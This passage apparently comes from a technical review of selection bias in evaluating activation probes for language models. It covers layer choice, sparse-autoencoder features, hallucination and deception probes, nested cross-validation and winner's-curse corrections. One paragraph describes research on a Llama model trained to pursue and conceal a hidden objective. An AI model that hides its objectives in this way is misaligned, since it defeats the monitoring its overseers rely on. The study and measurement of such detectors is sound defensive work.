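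Kramár and colleagues also trained 100 seeds per architecture on public classification datasets, where the training and test examples come from the same distribution. The seed that scored best on the test data beat the median seed by 0.011 AUROC on average. Even if this gain were all luck, correcting for it would remove little accuracy. Their attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had a median AUROC of 0.933 and gained 0.007 from picking the best seed, so it would keep at least 98% of its margin above guessing. Their linear probe went from 0.824 to 0.838 and would keep at least 96% of its margin.

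A search over architectures can produce more bias than a search over seeds. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the ones that score well. They believe a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness", because some seeds happened to suit the metric. The designs it found cut test error, but by less than expected from the search scores. Averaging over several seeds for each design reduced the problem.

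They then compared architectures with the selection step included. They resampled the seeds many times, picked the best of 100 by validation loss each time, and recorded which architecture had the lower test loss. Their preferred probe beat the linear probes in every resample, so that advantage doesn't depend on a lucky seed. It beat the AlphaEvolve design in 51% of resamples, so choosing between those two by test loss would have been close to chance. The resampling doesn't account for luck in the test examples, which stayed the same throughout.

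### Choosing a layer

Three studies of other kinds of probe measured how much the score falls when the builder stops using the test data to choose the layer. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model for information about the letters in words. It split the words into three groups and, for each group, chose the layer that did best on the other two. Accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 lower, depending on the task, than with the layer that did best on the test words.

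The loss was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the output layer but fell clearly below it with this method. In 11 others, the advantage remained. Some of the drop may come from picking a worse layer, if the validation recordings differ from the test recordings. But one would expect larger selection bias here, because brain-recording datasets often cover few people, and many recordings from the same person carry less information than the same number from different people.

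*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) chose the layer on validation data and then scored it on a test split. The correlation used as the score was lower on the test split for nine of 12 language models. The average difference, ignoring direction, was 4.3% of the score, and the largest was 14.1%. Nine or more of 12 would fall by chance about 7% of the time, so the result suggests a drop but does not firmly establish it. The scores of the models' top three layers differed by less than 0.015, so picking the wrong one of them would have lowered the score only slightly.

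These results fit the theory, since a search over a few dozen similar layers is narrow. Choosing the layer on the test data adds at most a point or two to measured accuracy when there are plenty of independent examples, but it can reverse a conclusion when there are few.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) chose a method by its validation AUROC and reported its test AUROC, a rule they called the "quiver of arrows". To find out whether SAE probes help, they added these probes to a quiver of ordinary methods and checked whether the reported score rose. The ordinary methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

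With ample balanced data, the rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Selection bias would produce this drop if some of the 14 had scored best on validation by luck. With scarce or unbalanced data, the rule picked SAE probes more often, for up to 40 datasets, and the average still did not improve. The comparison also depended on which tokens the ordinary probes could use. SAE probes did better on 19.6% of datasets when they could use every token and ordinary probes used only the last one, but on only 8.7% when both could use every token.

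Later work has not settled the question. On 12 of the same datasets, Kramár and colleagues beat the earlier logistic regression by an average of 3.1 points of AUROC with the AlphaEvolve designs, which use no dictionary. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team repeated the search for toxicity features with only a tenth of the data, about 400 texts per language, and kept about 99% of the classification performance. That is good evidence against a large selection bias in this case, because if the top features had ranked highly by luck, a much smaller sample would have picked different ones that did worse on the test texts. Toxicity may be an easy case, though, since toxic texts often contain distinctive words.

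Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much the learned features matter. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in which some parts kept, or stayed close to, their random starting values. One version fixed the feature directions, another fixed the weights that determine when a feature activates, and a third let the directions move only slightly. For each concept, such as the sentiment of a text or the topic of a news story, they picked the feature whose average value differed most between the classes and fitted a probe to that feature alone. The average accuracy was 0.72 with ordinary SAEs and 0.69 with the partly random ones, where guessing gives 0.50.

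Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large dictionary can inflate such scores, because some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. These chance matches differ from selection bias. A random direction that happens to point close to the one the model uses for sentiment will keep its accuracy on fresh examples because the match is real, whereas a feature that separates the classes only because of which examples were in the sample will drop to 0.50. The result therefore undermines the claim that the SAE discovered the concept, but it is no reason for an operator to expect the probe's accuracy to fall.

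Searches for deception features seldom include a re-test of accuracy. An independent researcher examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to pursue and conceal a hidden objective. For 3,573 prompts, the researcher compared a concealing answer with a confessing one on all 65,536 features of a public dictionary. Forty-three features passed a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. The pattern appeared again in a second release of the data but disappeared when the activations covered the whole conversation instead of just the answer.

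The correction makes it unlikely that many of the 43 features are pure noise, although at least one of those listed has a p-value above the stated cutoff. It does not correct their effect sizes. Features that barely pass such a strict threshold tend to have been helped by chance, so their measured differences are too large on average. The results also do not include an AUROC on fresh answers. Some of the features respond to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", so they may be better at identifying this model's way of dodging questions than at identifying concealment in general.

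### Hallucination: selected neurons and random ones

Picking neurons at random, without looking at the labels, cannot introduce selection bias at that step. Comparing selected neurons with random ones therefore shows how much selection bias could matter. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for four language models answering medical questions, with about 21,000 answers per model. They ranked the neurons in a layer by single-neuron AUROC, counting both directions, and fitted a logistic regression to the top ones. They also fitted one to 500 random neurons from that layer and another to the whole layer of 11,008 or 14,336 neurons.

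| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

Selection helped mainly in sets of fewer than about 50 neurons, and at about 300 neurons the random sets did as well. Vankadaru and colleagues do not make clear whether they ranked the neurons separately within each training fold or once on all the data. Ranking on all the data would have inflated the selected neurons' scores, but only very slightly for sets of about 300. Even if the whole advantage over random neurons were selection bias, the surviving share would be at least 97% for every model.

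They also chose the best of each model's 32 layers by its score, then reported that same score. The resulting bias is small because there are so many answers. Their 95% interval for BioMistral runs from 0.803 to 0.814, which implies a standard error of about 0.003. If all 32 layers were equally good and independent, the best would score about 0.006 too high.

A much larger part of the accuracy may come from recognising which set a question belongs to rather than from detecting hallucination. The answers came from four sets of questions, and BioMistral's hallucination rate ranged from 4.5% on one set to 61% on another. A probe that only recognised the set would already have an AUROC of 0.72 on the pooled data. Within the two sets of medical exam questions, the actual probe scored 0.72 and 0.66. Testing on fresh questions from the same four sets would not expose this problem, because the same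 shortcut would work on them.

*H-Neurons* (2025), by contrast, found that selection helped. It used an L1-penalised regression to pick a small fraction of each model's neurons, then tested the classifier on several collections of questions. In all six models, the selected neurons beat an equal number of random ones, often by more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. The two results may be compatible. Vankadaru and colleagues drew their random neurons from a layer they already knew to be informative, whereas the fractions in *H-Neurons* refer to all the neurons in a model, many of which may sit in less useful layers. Selection can then improve accuracy more, and the results on other question collections suggest that much of the improvement is real.

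### When reusing a test set does little harm

Results elsewhere in machine learning suggest that selection on test data often does less harm than the theory allows. Researchers have tuned image classifiers against the same public test sets for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets following the original procedures. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers kept nearly the same ranking, and those that scored higher on the old images tended to lose less. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test set, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, a form of distribution shift. In the same year, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final scores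 in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

Large test sets explain much of this. The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The best of 1,000 equally good classifiers with independent errors would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy. Image classifiers also make many of the same mistakes, which makes this overestimate even smaller, and new designs have often improved accuracy by several points.

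Choosing between finished probes on thousands of examples is similar, because the candidates are few, all work to some extent, and tend to fail on the same inputs. Kramár and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they used test data to measure how error changes as a probe passes more of its uncertain cases to a language model. They judged this harmless because they varied only one parameter.

The reassurance does not apply to small datasets or to dictionary searches that use few examples. AI Liar, one of the ten deception datasets, has 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers. At an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is 0.06, so the best of 23 equally good and independent probes would score 0.12 too high.

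It also does not cover the detection rate at a strict false-alarm limit, which is much noisier than AUROC and which most of these re-tests did not measure. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which compares ordinary and SAE-based probes for detecting lies, reports AUROC and the detection rate at a default threshold of 0.5, and leaves strict false-alarm limits to future work. In the re-tests of safety probes described here, only Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data with a heavy penalty for false alarms and then measured the errors on other data.

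## Splitting the data between selection and testing

A test score is free of selection bias only if the test examples were not used in any step of the search. Builders can break this rule early without noticing.

### Selecting features before cross-validation

Cross-validation is a common way to test a classifier when examples are scarce. The builder divides the data into, say, ten parts (folds), trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every fold has served as the test set. The classic mistake is to rank the features on all the data and then cross-validate only the classifier that uses the top ones. The builder has then used every test fold to choose the features.

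Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman warn against choosing predictors before cross-validating in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. The course slides *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* give a version of their example with 50 samples and 5,000 predictors, none of them related to the label. A researcher picks the 100 predictors most correlated with the label, then cross-validates a classifier on those 100. The cross-validated error rate is zero, although the true error rate is 50%.

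A short calculation explains the zero. With 25 samples in each class, a useless predictor needs a correlation of about 0.33 with the label, in either direction, to reach the top 100. Because the samples were used to choose the predictors, each sample lies on average 0.38 standard deviations towards its own class's side on each chosen predictor, a shift that fresh samples don't have. Leaving a sample out of training does not remove this shift. Over 100 predictors the shifts add up to 38 standard deviations, against a random spread of about 10, so even a simple sum would put almost every left-out sample in the right class.

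Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed the effect on two real datasets. One had 62 colon samples, some from tumours and some healthy, and 2,000 genes. The other had 72 leukaemia samples of two types and 7,129 genes. Earlier researchers had reported that two or three genes could classify nearly all the samples. When Ambroise and McLachlan chose three genes using all the data, the cross-validated error was 6.5% for colon cancer and zero for leukaemia. When they repeated the selection inside each training set, the errors were about 15% and 5%. Always guessing the more common class would be wrong about 35% of the time in both datasets, so about 70% of the apparent improvement over guessing survived the correction for colon cancer and about 85% for leukaemia.

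They also shuffled the colon labels 20 times. When they chose genes using all the data, the average cross-validated error was close to zero with 128 genes and around 10% with only eight. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the error was between 40% and 45%, as expected when the labels are unrelated to the genes.

Ranking SAE features on all the prompts and then cross-validating a logistic regression on the top 100 would be the same mistake. The remedy is to rank the features again in each fold, using only that fold's training prompts. The top 100 will often differ between folds, as Ambroise and McLachlan warned for genes.

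The textbook makes an exception for steps that ignore the labels, such as keeping the 1,000 predictors that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) questions this exception, since such steps still use the test examples. Rerunning them inside each fold avoids the problem and usually takes little extra computation. A public dictionary does not need to be retrained in each fold if its training text did not include the labelled prompts.

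### Choosing a layer on the test data

A milder form of the mistake is to fit every candidate on training data alone but choose among them by test score. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* distinguishes this from the first form. Three recent papers on hallucination probes chose layers in different ways, and only one chose by test score.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes on every layer of three models to tell truthful answers from false ones. Each of the four datasets had 400 items, split into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. For each model and dataset, the main table gives the AUROC of the layer with the highest average AUROC over three seeds, so the same scores were used to select the layer and to report its performance.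 The reported AUROCs for linear probes range from 0.904 to 1.000.

With about 40 test items per class, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.034. If all 33 candidate layers were equally good and had independent errors, the best would score 0.07 too high. But neighbouring layers make similar errors, and if the correlation between errors is 0.9, the excess falls to about 0.02. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would also lower the AUROC by at most 0.02. A drop from 0.91 to 0.89 would leave a surviving share of 95%.

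Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, chose layers using only the training data. They tested three models on three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples with five-fold cross-validation, and scored every layer with a second round of cross-validation within each training set. Their method, LayerMix, keeps the top five layers, trains a probe on each, and averages the predictions. Its mean AUROC was 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer picked with hindsight and 0.941 for always using the middle layer.

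The first two figures do not measure selection bias, because averaging five probes improves accuracy and could hide a loss from choosing without the test results. The middle layer is a better comparison because using it requires no search. Even if the hindsight layer's whole advantage over the middle layer were luck, 98% of its margin above guessing would remain. Lee and colleagues also ran a stricter check with separate inner and outer folds, and found that their scores were at most 0.010 too high.

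Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, went further and chose the layer without any data from the domain they tested on. They built detectors for a new domain with as few as 25 labelled questions, borrowing from detectors trained on five or six other domains. At every layer, and for each of those other domains, they used 70% of the questions to find a direction that separated the classes and measured its AUROC on the remaining 30%. They then picked the layer with the highest average AUROC across those domains. This choice adds no selection bias to the test scores, although the layer may not be the best one for the new domain.

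They needed a similar precaution when combining the detectors. The new domain's own detector would look more accurate than it is on the questions used to train it, so it would get too much weight. They therefore split those questions into three folds, scored each fold with detectors that had not been trained on it, and used those scores to set the weights. This technique is called cross-fitting.

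### Three ways to split correctly

The simplest correct procedure is a three-way split:

1. Divide the examples into a training set, a selection set and a test set.
2. Rank features and fit every candidate probe on the training set.
3. Score the candidates on the selection set, keep the best, and choose its threshold there.
4. Freeze the features, weights, layer and threshold.
5. Score the frozen probe once on the test set.

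The test score estimates the selected probe's accuracy with ordinary sampling noise and no selection bias. If the builder looks at the score, changes something and tests again on the same data, the test set becomes part of the selection process.

When there are too few examples to set some aside permanently, the builder can use nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the examples into K outer folds.
2. Set one fold aside and run the whole search on the others, using an inner round of cross-validation to choose the layer, the number of features and any other settings.
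3. Refit the winner on all the data outside the outer fold, and compute its AUROC on that fold.
4. Repeat for every outer fold and average the K scores.
5. Run the search once more on all the data to get the probe for use.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, compared nested with ordinary cross-validation on simulated data. With ordinary cross-validation, the lowest error among many settings substantially underestimated the true error, and nesting removed most of that bias. Nested cross-validation over 36 layers, with five folds at each level, takes about 1,100 fits including the final search, which is practical for linear probes.

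The third option is repeated splitting. The builder randomly splits the data into a selection set and a test set, chooses a winner on the first and scores it on the second, then averages the test scores over many such splits. The average depends less on any one split. But the splits reuse the same examples, so a hundred of them do not contain a hundred times as much information, and the spread of their scores is not a valid standard error. Ambroise and McLachlan tried a related method, the bootstrap, in which they drew samples with replacement, repeated the selection, and tested on the samples they had not drawn. On the colon data, the bootstrap was more biased than ten-fold cross-validation but had a slightly smaller typical error.

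Nested cross-validation and repeated splitting both estimate how well the search works on average, which can differ from the final probe's accuracy. One fold may choose layer 14 and another layer 17, and neither probe is the one deployed. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved a strong version of this for ordinary linear regression with normal noise. For a given set of inputs, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular fit is better or worse than usual. A single split has the same limitation if the builder later refits the model on all the data.

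Bates and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow, because each example is used for both training and testing. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They propose a correction to widen the intervals. They also call this nested cross-validation, but it does not choose settings.

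A researcher comparing ways to build probes wants the average over searches, but an operator about to deploy one particular probe needs the three-way split, with no refitting after the test.

### SIREN: repeated splitting for tuned language models

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, applied repeated splitting to language models with tuned prompts, in a reporting method called SIREN. It begins once the search is over and has left a fixed shortlist of candidates. It needs a pool of questions that the search did not use, and splits that pool repeatedly into a scoring part and a held-out part. In split r, candidate k gets a score Sᵣₖ on the scoring part and Tᵣₖ on the held-out part. The scoring part determines a weight for each candidate,

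qᵣₖ = exp(Sᵣₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵣⱼ/τ)

and the estimate for the split is Σₖ qᵣₖTᵣₖ. SIREN averages this over the splits. A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the top candidate, and a large one spreads it evenly.

Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, SIREN can calculate how much each question affects the final estimate through both the held-out scores and the weights. It computes confidence intervals by randomly reweighting the questions, without rerunning the search. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, intervals based on always picking the top candidate covered the true value only 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for smooth weights.

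Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions with 11 open models, two tuning methods (random search and a program called DSPy) and four search budgets. The table shows each reporting method's average distance from a reference value, in percentage points.

| Questions and tuner | Best score on the same data | Winner on one held-out split | Winner on repeated held-out splits | SIREN |
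|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

These figures overstate how well SIREN scores a winner. The reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the other methods differ from it partly because they estimate a different quantity. Zhang and colleagues also set τ to 1, which gives a prompt with 35% accuracy only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 25%, so SIREN's estimate is close to the plain average of the shortlist. Much of the "+3.06" is therefore the real advantage of the best prompt over an average one.

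The difference between the first and third columns of numbers is a better estimate of the selection bias, because both columns come from picking a single winner. It is between 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points in all four rows. This may still be slightly too large, because the prompt is chosen on fewer questions in the repeated splits and will sometimes be a worse one.

A probe builder could use the same method on a shortlist of finished probes, but would need a much smaller τ for the estimate to apply to the deployed probe.

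### Keeping related examples together

Random splitting assumes that the examples are independent, but in safety datasets they often aren't. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of each question and generated five answers to each version, giving 15 answers per question. If they had split the answers at random, nearly every test answer would have had other answers to the same question in the training set. A probe could then score well by learning which questions the model usually gets right. Li and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the split.

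As with label shuffling, whole conversations should stay together, and so should prompts from a single template. A builder should first assign each example to a group, then split by group at every level, including the inner folds of nested cross-validation. Otherwise the search will tend to select features that identify particular conversations, even if the final test set shares no groups with the rest of the data.

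Aiersilan's synthetic dataset shows how easily related items can end up in both the training and test sets. It covers 78 facts, such as the capital of France, with one true and one false statement for each. Those 156 statements are fewer than the dataset's 400 items, so facts must recur. The paper describes a split that balances the classes but does not mention keeping items about the same fact together. A random split would put almost every test fact in the training set as well, which may help explain why the AUROC on this dataset is 0.998 or higher.

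Leakage can lower the score as well as raise it. If every question has exactly one true and one false answer, a probe that memorises a question's label from one answer will get the other wrong. The builder cannot easily predict which effect will be larger.

Grouping also affects the standard error. If each group has m examples and the correlation within groups is ρ, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent examples. With 15 answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 8, so 1,500 answers to 100 questions give about as precise an average as 190 independent ones. Standard errors should therefore be calculated by resampling whole groups.

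The right way to group examples for the split depends on what will be new when the probe is in use. A monitor will always see new conversations, so examples from the same conversation should never be on both sides of the split. If attackers are likely to invent new templates, the builder should hold out whole templates too, although the score will then also reflect distribution shift.

### Fewer examples for selection mean a worse winner

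Examples held out for testing can't be used to choose a feature. The model from Hu and Tang gives an idea of how much this worsens the choice. Suppose again that 32,768 features have true AUROCs spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the builder has 100 labelled examples per class to divide between choosing a feature and testing it.

| Selection examples per class | Test examples per class | Average true AUROC of the winner | Standard error of the test score |
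|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.67 | no test |
| 80 | 20 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Without a test set, the builder would get the best feature on average but would report an AUROC of about 0.78 for it, which is 0.11 too high. Setting aside half the data for testing removes this overstatement but lowers the selected feature's true AUROC by about 0.03. With 1,000 examples per class, it would lower the true AUROC by less than 0.01.

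After the test, the builder can rerun the search on all the data and use the probe it selects, which will be slightly better on average. But the test score was measured on the old probe, so it is only a rough estimate of the new probe's accuracy, and probably slightly too low.

### Getting more out of the same examples

Statisticians have developed several ways to reduce this cost. They all rely on stronger assumptions than a plain split does.

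*Data carving*, which Fithian, Sun and Taylor introduced in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014), uses the selection data a second time. An ordinary split ignores the winner's selection score because it is biased. But if the rule for choosing the winner is known exactly, the bias can be calculated. Suppose the winner's true score is θ, its selection score S and test score T have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, and the runner-up scored c. If the candidates' errors are also independent, the likelihood of θ is proportional to

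φ((S − θ)/σ) · φ((T − θ)/σ) / [1 − Φ((c − θ)/σ)]

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. The denominator is the chance that a candidate with true score θ would have beaten the runner-up. Take S = 0.72, T = 0.64 and σ = 0.05. If the runner-up scored 0.70, the most likely value of θ is 0.64, so the selection score adds almost nothing. If the runner-up scored only 0.60, the most likely value is 0.68, the plain average of the two scores.

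Data carving requires a selection rule that can be written as a formula, such as picking the feature with the highest AUROC. Real features have correlated errors, which the calculation has to include. Data carving can't be used if a researcher looked at the results and changed the direction of the search.

*Data fission*, from Leiner, Duan, Wasserman and Ramdas (2023), divides the information in each measurement instead of dividing the examples. Let X be a candidate's score on all the data, with normal error of known standard deviation σ. The builder draws a random number Z from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation, and computes

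f = X + tZ and g = X − Z/t

for some positive t. The two results are independent, because their covariance is σ² − σ² = 0. The builder chooses the winner by f and reports its g, which has no selection bias. With t = 1, each has twice the variance of X, just as if it came from half the examples. A smaller t gives more of the information to the selection step.

Data fission has little advantage over an ordinary split when independent examples are plentiful. It is more useful when a few rare examples matter a great deal, because all of them contribute to both selection and testing. But the noise level has to be known or well estimated, and when candidates have correlated errors, the added noise needs the same correlations. With 32,768 features, that means matching the correlations of more than 500 million pairs.

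The *reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lets a team revise its probe without needing a new test set each time. The team never sees the holdout data directly. It submits each candidate to a program, which compares the candidate's training and holdout scores. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training score. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with a little noise added. Once the program has returned a fixed number of these noisy holdout scores, the team needs new data.

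Answers of the first kind reveal almost nothing about the holdout, so the team can ask very many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. The guarantee assumes independent examples and requires a holdout set much larger than the few hundred examples common in probe research. The method suits an operator who collects labelled traffic continuously and updates the same monitor many times.

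## Shrinking the score of the winning feature

If the search used every labelled example, a builder has no fresh data left and can only estimate how much luck contributed to the winner's score, then subtract that amount. Subtracting the excess found with shuffled labels takes too much from a strong feature. A better correction lowers the score a lot if the feature barely won and almost not at all if it won easily. Several methods from genetics and statistics do this, and they differ mainly in what they use besides the winner's own score: the threshold it passed, the runner-up's score, the scores of all the other features, or the search itself.

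### Conditional likelihood

Geneticists test up to millions of DNA variants for association with a disease and usually report only those that pass a strict significance threshold. Zhong and Prentice (*Bias reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios*) and Ghosh, Zou and Wright (*Estimating odds ratios in genome scans*, 2008) estimated the true effect that best explains a reported effect, given that the reported effect passed the threshold. Their method needs only the reported effect, its standard error and the threshold, so a reader can often apply it to a published result without the original data.

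For a probe feature, let z be the measured AUROC's distance from 0.5 in standard errors, μ the same distance for the true AUROC, and c the threshold. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, give the likelihood of μ as

L(μ) = φ(z − μ) / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)]

where φ and Φ are again the normal density and cumulative probability. The numerator is the usual likelihood. The denominator is the chance that a feature with true value μ passes the threshold in either direction. Dividing by it favours small values of μ, because a weak feature that passes must have had a high score. For a positive score well past the threshold, the last term is negligible, and setting the derivative of log L to zero gives

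z = μ + φ(c − μ) / Φ(μ − c)

The right-hand side is the average score of features that have true value μ and pass. The corrected estimate is therefore the value of μ that makes this average equal the observed score.

With 50 examples per class and 32,768 features, a two-sided Bonferroni correction puts the threshold at c = 4.81 standard errors. The AUROC of a useless feature has a standard error of 0.058, so a feature must reach an AUROC of 0.779 to pass.

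| Reported AUROC | Corrected AUROC | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.52 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 0.66 | 52% |
| 0.85 | 0.83 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 0.897 | 99% |

We can check two of these rows by hand. An AUROC of 0.80 is 5.17 standard errors above guessing. A feature with a true AUROC of 0.657 is 2.71 standard errors above guessing, so it passes 1.8% of the time. When it passes, its average score is 2.71 + 2.46 = 5.17. An AUROC of 0.90 is 6.89 standard errors above guessing. A feature with a true AUROC of 0.897 is 6.84 above, so it passes 98% of the time, and its average passing score is 6.84 + 0.05 = 6.89.

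These figures assume normally distributed scores and use the null standard error throughout, but the real standard error shrinks as the true AUROC rises. Accounting for this would raise the corrected value for an AUROC of 0.80 from about 0.66 to about 0.68.

*Genetic architecture and biology of youth-onset type 2 diabetes* gets a confidence interval from the same likelihood by keeping every value whose log-likelihood is close enough to the maximum. For a reported score of 0.80, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.88, and the likelihood is nearly flat between 0.56 and 0.73. The feature passed a strict test, so it is unlikely to be useless, but a score so close to the threshold is weak evidence of how good the feature is. For a reported score of 0.90, the interval starts at 0.76.

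Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, point out that no unbiased estimate exists when the only data are those that produced the selection. They propose an unbiased estimate that combines the original score with a replication study and is more precise than the replication alone. Forde and colleagues also find that conditional likelihood tends to overcorrect scores close to the threshold.

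The method fails if the stated threshold is not the one the builder used. If the builder would have reported the best feature even at 0.76, then reporting did not depend on passing 0.779, and the calculation corrects for the wrong selection rule.

### Conditioning on the runner-up

When a builder simply keeps the top feature, the correction has to account for a different condition, which is that the winner beat the runner-up. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) works out the corrected estimate for this case. Its examples are the best treatment in a trial and the best investment strategy in a backtest. The method uses the scores of all the candidates and the variances and correlations of their errors to produce a corrected score and a confidence interval.

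Let w and r be the winner's and runner-up's distances from 0.5 in standard errors, and suppose the errors are independent. The corrected value is the μ that satisfies

Φ(μ − w) = ½ Φ(μ − r)

At this μ, a score that beats the runner-up is equally likely to fall above or below the observed score. The estimate is therefore too high half the time and too low the other half.

With 50 examples per class and a winning feature that scores 0.80, the corrected AUROC depends heavily on the runner-up's score. It is 0.797 if the runner-up scored 0.70, 0.775 if it scored 0.75, and 0.70 if it scored 0.78. When one candidate is far ahead, the correction disappears and the confidence interval is the usual uncorrected one.

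This method works poorly when the top candidates nearly tie. With the runner-up at 0.78, the 95% interval for the winner runs from 0.17 to 0.90, which is too wide to be useful. An alternative, the projection interval, is wide enough to cover all the candidates at once, whichever one wins. For 32,768 independent features, it would run from 0.52 to 1. Andrews and colleagues combine the two in a hybrid interval, which stays close to the ordinary interval when there is a clear winner and can't become much wider than the projection interval when there isn't.

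Near-ties are common in a dictionary, but many are between features that respond to nearly the same thing and so have correlated errors. Shared errors do little to decide which feature wins, so the winner's score needs less correction. If the errors of the winner and runner-up have correlation ρ, the cutoff in the formula changes from r to (r − ρw)/(1 − ρ). With scores of 0.80 and 0.78 and a correlation of 0.9, the cutoff falls to an AUROC of 0.60 and the correction nearly disappears. In a real dictionary, the cutoff is the highest value given by any competitor, which may be an unrelated feature with a lower score than the runner-up.

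Andrews and colleagues applied their method to an experiment on matching donations to a charity. The corrected estimates for the best treatment fell below the lower end of the conventional confidence interval. The theory assumes normal errors with known variances and correlations, but they show that estimates of these variances and correlations are good enough in large samples. Like data carving, the method takes the selection rule as given.

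### Tweedie's formula

Unlike the two methods so far, Tweedie's formula corrects a feature's score using the overall distribution of scores. If the scores of 32,000 features look like pure noise, a high score deserves more suspicion than the same score would in a dictionary where thousands of features do well. Robbins first reported the formula in 1956, and *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (Efron, 2011) examines its merits and limits.

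Suppose the true values μ follow some unknown distribution g, and each measured z is the true value plus standard normal noise. The density of measured scores is then p(z) = ∫ φ(z − μ) g(μ) dμ. The derivative of φ(z − μ) with respect to z is (μ − z) φ(z − μ), so

p′(z) = ∫ (μ − z) φ(z − μ) g(μ) dμ = p(z) · (E[μ | z] − z)

and dividing by p(z) gives

E[μ | z] = z + d/dz log p(z)

The distribution g no longer appears, so the average true value of features that scored z depends only on how steeply the density of measured scores falls at z. The density falls in the upper tail, so the correction there is downward.

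If the true values are normally distributed, the formula multiplies every score's distance from 0.5 by the constant h², as in Hu and Tang's model. For other distributions, the shrinkage varies with the score. The table compares two dictionaries, assuming 50 examples per class. In one, the true AUROCs of all the features are spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the other, 99% of features are useless and the true AUROCs of the rest have a standard deviation of 0.15.

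| Reported AUROC | All features slightly informative | 1% of features informative | Conditional likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.57 | below threshold |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.897 |

A feature with a reported AUROC of 0.90 can have a true AUROC of 0.67 or 0.85, depending on the other features in the dictionary. Conditional likelihood barely changes the 0.90 because it doesn't account for how rare such strong features are.

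If the estimated density is right, the corrected value holds however the builder picked the feature, whether by rank, by threshold or by looking through the list. *False discovery rates* makes this point about interval estimates from the same family of methods, empirical Bayes, which estimates the distribution of true effects from the data. It adds that the intervals' usefulness depends on estimating that distribution reliably, which is notoriously difficult.

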